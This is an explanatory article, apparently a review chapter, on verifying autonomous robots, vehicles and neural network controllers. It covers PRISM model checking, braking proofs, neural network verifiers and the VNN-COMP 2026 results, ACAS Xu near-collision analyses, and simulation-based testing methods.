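Ordinary model checking determines whether a bad outcome is possible. For a robot in a real building it often is, so it is more useful to know how probable the outcome is. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM calculate this using a model that assigns a probability to each step. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) defines the most common kind of model, a discrete-time Markov chain, as a finite set of states with an initial state and, for each state, a probability distribution over the states that can follow. A query such as P=? [F *success*] returns the probability of ever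 reaching a successful state.

Abeywickrama and colleagues used PRISM for the inspection robot. Besides the 1% risk per move of straying into a forbidden zone, they entered an 8% chance of a warning-level reading at each new point and a 2% chance of a critical one. They give no source for these fixed figures, which seem to be illustrative.

The published model is small enough to solve by hand. Let *x*ₙ be the probability of completing the four-move patrol when *n* moves remain and the robot is about to make the next one. With one move left, the only danger is the forbidden zone, so *x*₁ = 0.99. With more moves left, the robot must avoid the forbidden zone, then avoid halting because of critical radiation, and then complete the rest:

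*x*ₙ = 0.99 × 0.99 × *x*ₙ₋₁

The second 0.99 comes from the same slip that produced the earlier counterexample. After a critical reading, the safety controller can halt the robot or the navigator can drive on, and PRISM treats the two steps as equally likely in this kind of model. Although 2% of readings are critical, the robot therefore halts after only 1% of readings. The probability of completing the patrol is *x*₄ = 0.99⁷, or about 93.2%.

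The table shows the results for the published model and for two variations, all worked out by hand in this way.

| Outcome of a mission | Published model | If the robot always halts at once | If the forbidden-zone risk is 2% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the patrol | 93.2% | 90.4% | 89.5% |
| Enters a forbidden zone | 3.9% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| Halts because of critical radiation | 2.9% | 5.8% | 2.9% |

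Correcting the slip doubles the proportion of missions that end in a halt. Doubling the assumed risk per move nearly doubles the chance of entering a forbidden zone, so the robot no longer meets a 5% limit. PRISM's arithmetic is reliable in each case, so confidence in the answer depends on the model and the numbers people put into it.

Abeywickrama and colleagues' model lets the operator send commands in Patrol mode, and PRISM counts each command as a step. Their query about finishing within five steps therefore does not measure what its English description suggests. The result is only about 5%, because operator commands usually use up some of the five steps before the robot has made its four moves.

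Other researchers have used PRISM with different sources of numbers. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) applies it to data from robot swarm simulations to find the probability that a robot enters a prohibited area around a fire exit. These numbers have some evidence behind them, but they are only as realistic as the simulator. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), a mail-delivery robot must keep the probability of running out of power below 0.5 at every position away from its charger. In the model, an idle robot is equally likely to stay put or move to any adjacent office. If real mail requests came mostly from distant offices, the battery might run down more often than the model predicts.

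Engineers can also use probabilities to model components they cannot describe exactly. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) models a farm robot's learned perception system this way. The researchers drew the robot's behaviour as a diagram, from which software generated the PRISM model. The model was larger than they had expected, and they stress the need to choose a level of detail that keeps the computation manageable.

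### Proofs about continuous motion

All these methods work on finite sets of states, but a moving robot's speed and position vary continuously. Engineers can divide these values into steps, which loses precision, or they can use theorem proving, in which a person and a program build a mathematical proof that covers every value. Farrell and colleagues recommend theorem proving for precise reasoning about low-level control. Theorem provers such as KeYmaera X handle hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with separate decisions by a controller.

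For example, a robot moving toward a wall at speed *v* from distance *d* can stop in time if *v*² ≤ 2*bd*, where *b* is the rate at which its brakes reduce the speed. This is because 2*bd* − *v*² stays constant while the robot brakes. The distance shrinks at rate *v*, so 2*bd* falls at rate 2*bv*. The speed drops at rate *b*, so *v*² also falls at rate 2*bv*. If 2*bd* − *v*² was zero or more when braking began, it is still zero or more when the robot stops. At that point *v* is zero, so *d* cannot be negative and the robot has not hit the wall.

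The controller also needs a rule for when it may speed up. Suppose it makes a decision every *t* seconds and can accelerate at rate *a*. It may accelerate only if it could still stop after doing so for a full interval:

*d* ≥ *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b*

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next decision, and the last is the braking distance from the new speed. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 metres per second squared and a decision every tenth of a second, the rule requires about 41 centimetres of clear space. The same calculation shows a gap in the *Safe-ROS* requirement to stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. With the same brakes, a robot can stop in that distance only if it is moving slower than about 0.45 metres per second, even if it reacts instantly.

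The proof covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance, which no finite search could do. It assumes that the wall stays still, the robot measures the distance correctly and the brakes always achieve the rate *b*. The brakes may not achieve that rate on a wet floor, so engineers still have to measure braking on the surfaces where the robot will work.

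## How can a neural network that makes decisions be verified?

A model checker works through a controller's states one by one, but a neural network's inputs are usually continuous quantities, such as distances and angles, and even a narrow range contains more values than anyone could try. Engineers therefore ask about a whole region of inputs at once. They choose a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, and try to prove that the network *f* satisfies:

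*f*(*x*) ∈ *Y* for every *x* ∈ *X*

The property holds if every input in a region *X* produces an output in a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. For a collision-avoidance network, *X* might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and *Y* every output that commands a turn. This is an open-loop property because it concerns a single decision. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. The verifier may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

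### Bounding the output

A typical network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, *z*), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training fixes the weights, so the finished network is a very long but explicit formula.

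Here is a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1, two neurons and one output *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 0.5)

*h*₂ = max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

*y* = 1 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose *y* must never fall below 0.4. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the range of each layer's values from the range of the layer before it. Since *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.5, and so does *h*₂. The output is then at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because they allow both neurons to reach 0.5 at once, although *h*₁ reaches it only at *x* = 1 and *h*₂ only at *x* = 0.

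Splitting the region, which is called branching, removes the problem:

- When *x* is between 0 and 0.5, *x* − 0.5 is never positive, so *h*₁ = 0. Only *h*₂ can lower the output, by at most 0.5, so *y* ≥ 0.5.
- When *x* is between 0.5 and 1, *h*₂ = 0. Only *h*₁ can lower the output, again by at most 0.5, so *y* ≥ 0.5.

The two halves cover the whole region, so *y* is at least 0.5 everywhere and the requirement holds.

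A verifier can also tighten the bounds by writing each one as a formula in *x* instead of a fixed number. Over the whole region, *h*₁ is at most *x*/2 and *h*₂ is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and gives *h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ 0.5, so *y* ≥ 0.5 without splitting the region. In larger networks the cancellation is only partial, so verifiers compute linear bounds first and split the region wherever the bounds are inconclusive. This combination is called branch and bound.

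### Complete solvers and their cost

A verifier is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks because each neuron has only two modes, outputting zero or passing its sum through unchanged. Fixing every neuron's mode reduces the network to a linear formula, which standard methods can solve exactly. In the example, the formula is *y* = 0.5 + *x* on the left half and *y* = 1.5 − *x* on the right.

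Verifying a neural network is difficult because its neurons can be in so many combinations of modes. A network of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of them, but not in the worst case. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that the computation required by Reluplex, the first solver of its kind built specifically for deep neural networks, grows exponentially with the size of the network.

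Verifiers therefore start with the steps that take the least computation. Many first search for a counterexample by repeatedly changing an input in small steps that bring the output closer to violating the requirement. If the requirement had been *y* ≥ 0.6, this search would soon have reached *x* = 0, where *y* is 0.5. If the search fails, the verifier computes bounds, and only then starts splitting. An incomplete verifier stops before splitting and may return "unknown".

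The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on how many neurons it has than on how many of them can change mode within the input region being checked. In one set of test problems, a network is rewritten so that more of its neurons can change mode but it still computes exactly the same function, and the same property becomes harder to prove.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

An annual competition has compared verifiers on shared problems since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 checks, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, using linear bounds and branching on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which two developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with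 3,108. A deliberately simple entry that searched for counterexamples and computed bounds, but never split the region, settled 1,551.

The table gives the winner's results on seven groups of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property checked | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 each | The advisory is sensible for a stated range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
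| Aircraft taxiing from camera images | 203,000 | The steering output stays close to a simple linear rule | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label survives a minute camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a slight change to every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | As above | 139 | 38 | 23 |
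| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | As above, with small and larger changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every check on a network of 138 million parameters but left many undecided on transformers about two thousand times smaller. These transformers use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. For the transformers, the designers removed images that a basic method could already prove and images with an easily found counterexample, so the 77 undecided cases come from a deliberately difficult sample.

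Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the winning verifier could also prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

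### ACAS Xu and its neural networks

The controller in the table's first row, ACAS Xu, has the longest history of any in this field. It is the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems intended to replace the one that now warns airline pilots of a collision. ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: do nothing, or turn left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

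The designers worked out the advisories in advance and stored them in a table. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, describes a grid of 120 million situations with a score for each advisory, or 600 million numbers in all. Even after the designers thinned it out, the table took up about 2 gigabytes, possibly too much for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores. Each has six layers of 50 neurons, and together they hold about 600,000 numbers and take up 5 megabytes.

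Once a second, one of the 45 networks receives the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, two angles, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs.

The 2017 Reluplex paper defined ten open-loop properties for these networks, which became the field's standard test. Early checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of property and network with a limit of about two minutes each. In 47 of these combinations, there is an input for which the network's output violates the property.

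A single counterexample doesn't show how common violations are. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses the same splitting technique to bound the share of the input region that violates a property. For one ACAS Xu property and three of the networks, the method bounded this share to within a margin of less than 0.7% in under an hour. The calculation assumes that all inputs in the region are equally likely, but in real encounters some are more likely than others.

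Even if all ten properties held for every network, the aircraft could still collide. Each property covers one decision, but an encounter involves a long series of them, and a sensible left turn now may be followed by a right turn ten seconds later. People want the system to satisfy a closed-loop property: an aircraft that follows the networks' advisories second by second never comes too close to another.

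Early closed-loop results were narrow. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues traced every possible outcome for ten encounters, with only limited uncertainty about where the aircraft started. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) proved closed-loop safety for simpler networks inspired by ACAS X, but found that looser limits on how the aircraft could move might lead to unsafe encounters.

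### Near-collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove closed-loop safety for the original 45 networks across their whole operating range. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and that the aircraft receiving advisories follows each one instantly, also at constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should be safe at least under these.

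They worked backwards from the accident:

1. They took every possible near-collision, meaning that the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and divided these situations into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and last advisory.
2. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid and ran the networks on each grid point. They discarded any point where the networks would have issued a different advisory from the one that led to the near-collision.
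4. They repeated the process, second by second, until either no earlier situation remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

If the search runs out of earlier situations, nothing leads to that group of near-collisions. If it reaches the edge of the system's range, it has found a complete route from normal flight to a near-collision.

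Because of the rounding, this method analyses a slightly altered, "quantized" system. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each suspicious starting point on the original networks without rounding. They usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute.

In one case, the own aircraft was slow and began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but still could not get clear. In a more worrying case, the own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. Such a system can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened. In a third case, the advisory changed from a gentle left to a sharp right a few seconds before the near-collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. The intruder's direction had hardly changed, but the network's input had jumped from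 one end of its range to the other.

Most of the failures involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with a fast own aircraft. They proved the quantized system safe when the own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour), out of a full range of 100 to 1,200. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not extend to the original networks, and they found a near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, just below the proven range.

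### How simulation compared

Earlier researchers tested the networks by simulating 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and typical manoeuvres, and estimated the probability of a near-collision at about 1 in 10,000. This kind of estimate cannot distinguish near-collisions caused by noise from those caused by the networks.

Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size, 1.5 million simulations each, under their own ideal assumptions, choosing speeds and angles at random from the whole operating range. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 near-collisions on average, or roughly one in 88,000 simulations. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

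The simulations also missed the more surprising failures. In 150 million same-altitude runs, every near-collision occurred with the own aircraft flying at 452 feet per second or slower, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. An engineer relying on the simulations could have concluded that the system was safe at moderate speeds.

These counts do not predict accident rates, because real aircraft do not fly at random speeds and angles. Rare-event search can also find failures more efficiently than uniform random sampling, by directing simulations towards them. But no number of simulations without a near-collision would have justified the claim that near-collisions were impossible, which was false under these assumptions.

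Bak and Tran's paper covers an early prototype of ACAS Xu, as its title states. The networks compress a preliminary version of the table, so the results do not show that the ACAS Xu described in current aviation standards, which covers a far larger range of situations, has the same faults.

### What researchers have proved since

No one can prove that the original networks are safe over their whole range, because the counterexamples are real. Later work has therefore changed the networks, the conditions or the claim being proved.

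Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, published a series of closed-loop problems of increasing difficulty and judged that the tools of the time could not solve the full version, in which all speeds and angles can vary. They also relaxed the idealized assumption that the intruder flies straight. In a million random simulations with a straight-flying intruder, about 8 ended in a near-collision. When the intruder held a steady turn, about 410 to 600 did, depending on the turn's direction and sharpness. A proof covering every straight-flying intruder would therefore still leave out many dangerous encounters.

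Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, derive a closed-loop guarantee from an open-loop check. They start with a rule already proven safe, such as the rule for when the robot approaching a wall may speed up. The proof covers any controller that obeys the rule, for any length of time. They then need to show only that the network obeys the rule in every situation the proof covers, which can be checked by looking at single decisions. Safe rules often contain terms that most verifiers cannot handle, such as the square of the speed, so the paper also introduces a tool that breaks these checks into linear pieces.

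Researchers applied a verification method to neural networks that give aircraft climb and descend advisories. In some scenarios, they proved that the networks were safe over an unlimited time. In others, they produced a complete list of the unsafe regions, which engineers could use to retrain the network or decide when a fallback controller should take over. The guarantee still depends on the model of how aircraft move.

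Using simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, Christensen and colleagues instead ran a network on every grid point in the original table and, wherever its advisory was wrong, stored the correct one in a small extra table. In flight, the system checks the extra table first and uses the network only if there is no entry. The networks were right on at least 97% of the data. Replacing the original tables with networks and extra tables shrank the horizontal system by a factor of nearly a thousand and the vertical one by a factor of more than ten.

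The combined system matches the table at every grid point by construction, but the check guarantees nothing between grid points. An earlier version of the method covered whole regions, but only at one altitude and one pair of speeds. The system also reproduces any mistake in the table, so validating the table is a separate task.

### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Most verifiers model a network's calculations using exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, starting with 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different outputs from the same network.

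Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. The verifier may round a bound in the wrong direction, or the deployed network may compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof. A safety margin helps with both. In the small example above, the requirement was *y* ≥ 0.4 and the proof established *y* ≥ 0.5, so tiny rounding errors could not invalidate the result, as they could have if the requirement had been exactly 0.5.

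The problem has affected the competition's rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the region and recomputed the network's output with one fixed version of standard software. They accept that this is a compromise, since that software also rounds.

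Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but people usually have to trust a reported proof without checking it. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer checks, while the winner reported 123. No other tool produced a counterexample to any of ACT's proofs, but the designers of those problems had removed most images with known counterexamples, so false proofs would have been hard to expose. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other problems as wrong.

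One way to guard against errors in the verifier is to have it produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate and much simpler program can check. The competition's organisers want to require certificates eventually. However, a certificate for a proof about real numbers does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

Input quantization avoids the issue by adding a step that rounds every input to a fixed grid before it enters the network. Engineers then run the network on every grid point, so each result is an output the network actually computed. The method works for a network of any size or design. The guarantee carries over to the deployed system only if the tests use the same software and processor, or ones that produce identical results.

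The computation needed to test a network at every point on a grid of input values depends on the number of inputs. Five inputs with 100 values each give 10 billion points, few enough to test if the network is small. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and even if each could take only two values, there would be more than 10⁹⁰⁰ possible images.

### Networks that take images

Engineers could at least specify what they wanted ACAS Xu to do, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, they have no *X* to put into the formula, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

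Researchers usually verify local robustness instead. They take one photograph with a known label and try to prove that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to some small amount. This property is precise, but it covers only images almost identical to the original, so a proof for a photograph of a pedestrian doesn't cover the same pedestrian in the rain or one step to the left. Some researchers use more natural changes, such as camera movements, but these are also tiny. In the competition's indoor recognition problems, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

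Another approach is to model the camera and verify that model together with the controller. The competition's taxiing problem does this by feeding the output of an image-generating network into the steering network. The first network was trained to generate runway-camera images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network takes these four numbers instead of thousands of pixels, so engineers can check its output for every position and heading in a range. Nine verifiers settled all 60 checks and found that in 59 of them the output stayed within a stated margin of a simple linear rule. An analysis of the closed loop can then use the linear rule, plus the margin, in place of the network.

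The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces glare on a wet runway, the proof doesn't cover that glare. Engineers need tests with real photographs to judge how closely the generated images match those the camera will capture. A generator can also fail to draw what was requested. In another set of problems, one network draws a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The winning verifier proved that the estimate stayed close to the request in 8 of 21 checks and found violations in 12.

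Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose separating perception from decision-making instead. The perception network outputs a list of objects with positions and error bounds, and an assume/guarantee specification states when those bounds should hold. Verifiers can then focus formal proof on the components that use the list, because their inputs have a clear meaning.

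The error bounds still come from tests. If engineers find that the distance estimate is within 2 metres of the truth 99% of the time, they can prove that the car brakes soon enough whenever the error is below 2 metres, but the proof does not cover the remaining 1%. In practice, teams combine several kinds of evidence. Farrell and colleagues report that the developers of the pipe-following underwater vehicle verified parts of the closed loop and the networks that interpret the sonar images, and used simulation to validate their models.

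## What can simulation and physical trials show before deployment?

Proofs cover the parts of a system that engineers can describe mathematically. To learn how its sensors, software and moving parts behave together, engineers have to run the whole system in a simulator or in the physical world. Each run tests one course of events, so the strength of the evidence depends on which runs engineers choose and how closely those runs resemble the real task.

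### Choosing scenarios

Most of this work concerns road vehicles, and engineers organise the tests around scenarios. A scenario sets out the road, the weather, the other road users and their behaviour over time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, describes how engineers write some scenarios by hand, generate others by varying numerical parameters, and reconstruct the rest from driving recordings and crash reports.

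The operational design domain determines which scenarios to test. For a car designed for motorways, one scenario is a vehicle cutting in from the next lane. Engineers give each parameter a range that fits the domain, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed of 60 to 120 kilometres per hour. They then choose specific values, such as a gap of 12 metres at 100 kilometres per hour on a wet road. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) specifies what must be added to a scenario to make it a test case, including an objective, a sequence of steps, a test platform and an expected result.

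Coverage is the share of relevant possibilities that the tests have exercised, and it depends heavily on what engineers count. If the domain has ten conditions, such as rain, light and traffic density, each with five levels, there are about 9.8 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of levels, such as heavy rain at dusk, so a developer could truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs after testing less than 0.001% of the combinations. Those tests could easily miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. ISO also considers coverage of the requirements, and judges test cases by how frequent, critical and complex they are.

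There is no agreed standard for how much test coverage is enough. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) left open how an assessor could be sure that the tests cover the domain sufficiently. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" among the difficulties with components whose workings testers cannot inspect. For neural networks, some engineers measure how varied the test inputs are or what share of the neurons the tests activate. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such measures provide little evidence about the safety of the whole system.

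A count of scenarios or simulated miles is weak evidence of safety. A million simulated miles on an empty motorway hardly test a car's response to other drivers, and ten thousand simulations of another car cutting in add little if it always leaves a comfortable gap. The pass rate in simulation also doesn't show how often the car will fail in service. If a car fails 20 of 1,000 scenarios that engineers chose for their difficulty, it might fail once in a thousand journeys or once in a million, depending on how often such situations arise. Choosing scenarios at random avoids the bias towards difficult ones but can miss whole groups of failures, as it did with the ACAS Xu neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

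### From simulated parts to real roads

Developers usually start with everything simulated, then replace the simulated parts with real ones. The table shows the usual stages. Lambertenghi and colleagues define the first four, though teams use the names differently.

| Stage | What is real | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing: the driving logic and its surroundings are both computer models | Mistakes in the design, before anyone writes the final code |
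| Software in the loop | The driving software | Programming errors and bad decisions, across very many scenarios |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and some hardware, such as the car's computer | Delays, overloads and faulty connections |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole vehicle, with some or all of its surroundings virtual | How the actual brakes, steering and tyres respond |
| Closed track | The vehicle and the road, with dummies or trained drivers as traffic | Glare, spray and reflections in real sensor data |
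| Supervised trial | Everything, with a person ready to take over | Behaviour by other people that nobody thought to put in a scenario |

Runs become slower and more expensive further down the table, and dangerous situations become harder to stage. Many teams therefore use all the stages, running large numbers of scenarios in software and repeating selected ones on the track.

Tests at the same stage can cover different parts of the system. A real car on a track might receive images from its own cameras or from a simulator, and the cameras are tested only in the first case. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore record separately whether each of six elements is real: the road and weather, the other road users, sensing, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, its physical motion, and the computer that runs the driving software.

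Tests also differ in whether the system's actions affect what happens next. Engineers can replay a recorded drive to new software, but if the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recording doesn't change. A closed-loop simulator updates the scene after every action. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that the two kinds of test can differ in which inputs cause failures.

Supervised trials come closest to real operation, but the supervisor can change the outcome by intervening. When a safety driver takes over a car, for example, engineers do not see what the car would have done, and they often estimate it with a simulator. Such trials are also usually far too short to show that serious failures are acceptably rare.

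### Searching for the most likely failure

Since dangerous events are rare in ordinary driving, random simulation spends most of its runs on uneventful journeys. Adaptive stress testing looks instead for the most probable way to make the system fail. A search program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements, and the system under test reacts as usual. After each run, the program receives a score:

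score = log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ) − penalty

Here *p*(*x*ₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step *t*, given what has happened so far. The penalty is zero if the system failed; otherwise it is large and increases with the distance by which the system avoided failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure gets the highest score.

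Suppose a car has three chances to detect a pedestrian and misses her with probability 0.1 each time. It hits her if it misses all three times, which has probability 0.1³, or 0.001. It also hits her if it misses her only the first time but its brakes are weak, which they are on one journey in a thousand. The probability of that sequence is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.00008. The search should settle on the first sequence, which is about twelve times as likely. It can get there step by step, because two misses bring the car closer to the pedestrian than one does, and the score rises as the car gets closer.

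*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X in simulated encounters with one and with several other aircraft. The search was better at finding near-collisions than random simulation, and the near-collisions it found were more probable.

A search for failures can produce examples but does not measure how often failures occur, and finding none does not prove that none exist. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* describes two further problems from tests of a mobile robot's collision avoidance. The learned search could keep producing similar tests, and it sometimes earned a high score through behaviour the researchers had not intended. Engineers therefore have to inspect the failures and vary the search, especially after they fix the first fault it finds.

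### Estimating how often failures occur

Importance sampling also makes dangerous events more common in the simulator, but then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 if it does not. After *N* simulated runs, the estimated failure rate is:

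estimate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *F*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ) over all *N* runs

If the simulator produces a scenario 5,000 times more often than it occurs in real operation, each failure in that scenario counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is correct on average as long as the simulator can produce every scenario in which the system might fail.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out without looking in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the car fails to stop for 10% of those who do. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A million ordinary simulations would contain about 10 failures. Engineers could instead make the pedestrian step out in half of all runs, so that each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 such runs, they would expect 500 pedestrians to step out and the car to fail 50 times:

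estimate = (50 × 0.0002)/1,000 = 0.00001

This answer is correct, with a typical random error of about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need more than five million runs to be as precise.

The estimate can miss kinds of failure that the engineers did not expect. Suppose the car also fails in 1 of every 10,000 encounters in which the pedestrian waits, perhaps because of low sun. The true failure rate is then about eleven times the estimated 1 in 100,000. But only about 500 of the 1,000 runs have a waiting pedestrian, so there is about a 95% chance that no such failure would appear and the estimate would stay close to 1 in 100,000. The estimate also depends on how often the engineers assume people step out. If people actually step out twice as often, failures in those encounters are also twice as common as estimated, and running more simulations would not correct the error.

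In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues drove a real car on highway and urban test tracks and fed its software virtual traffic. They had used records of ordinary driving to train the virtual vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and they reweighted the results to keep the estimate unbiased. They found that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

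### Comparing a simulator with reality

A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence. One that is harsher than reality, or simply wrong, produces false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults the real system does not have. False confidence is the greater danger in a deployment decision.

Engineers can run the same scenario in simulation and in a physical trial, then compare the sensor data, the vehicle's movement, the software's decisions or the safety outcome, such as the smallest distance to another road user. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey, 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 (26%) used measures from more than one of these groups. Using several groups matters because a better-looking camera image may make no difference to the car's decisions, while a small error in braking can change the safety outcome.

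*VP-AutoTest* (2025) presents a test platform that mixes virtual and physical elements. It compares the platform's trajectories with real ones, using correlation and an error measure that gives extra weight to large errors, and reports that they are highly consistent. Even when such measures show close agreement, simulated and real tests can disagree about safety. Suppose a car must stop at least 1.2 metres from a pedestrian. In three real tests it stops at 1, 2 and 3 metres, and in the matching simulations at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 metres. The correlation is perfect and the error is always half a metre, but in the first test the simulated car passes and the real one fails. A simulator with that error could still be good enough for scenarios with wide margins, so a simulation's credibility has to be judged for a particular use.

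Automated driving had no internationally agreed way to make that judgement until 7 October 2026, when ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, *Qualification of virtual test environments*. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. The specification sets criteria and procedures for assessing simulators in open-loop and closed-loop tests. An earlier ISO summary listed model-in-the-loop and software-in-the-loop testing as examples, with possible extension to tests that include hardware or a vehicle.

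Highways News' November 2026 report, *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, describes a scheme that qualifies a simulator based on its performance, development process and use. Manufacturers can cite the qualification when seeking approval under a new United Nations regulation, which requires them to show that their test environments are credible. They must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

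The specification does not cover the validation of individual models inside the simulator, such as sensor or vehicle-motion models, or the performance of the driving system. A developer with a qualified simulator therefore still needs evidence that, for example, its radar model is accurate in rain. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls for documented validation of these models and of other components, including the scenario database, the sampling method, and the dummies and measuring equipment on the test track. An error in any of these can distort the result.

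### A gripper that was weaker than its requirement

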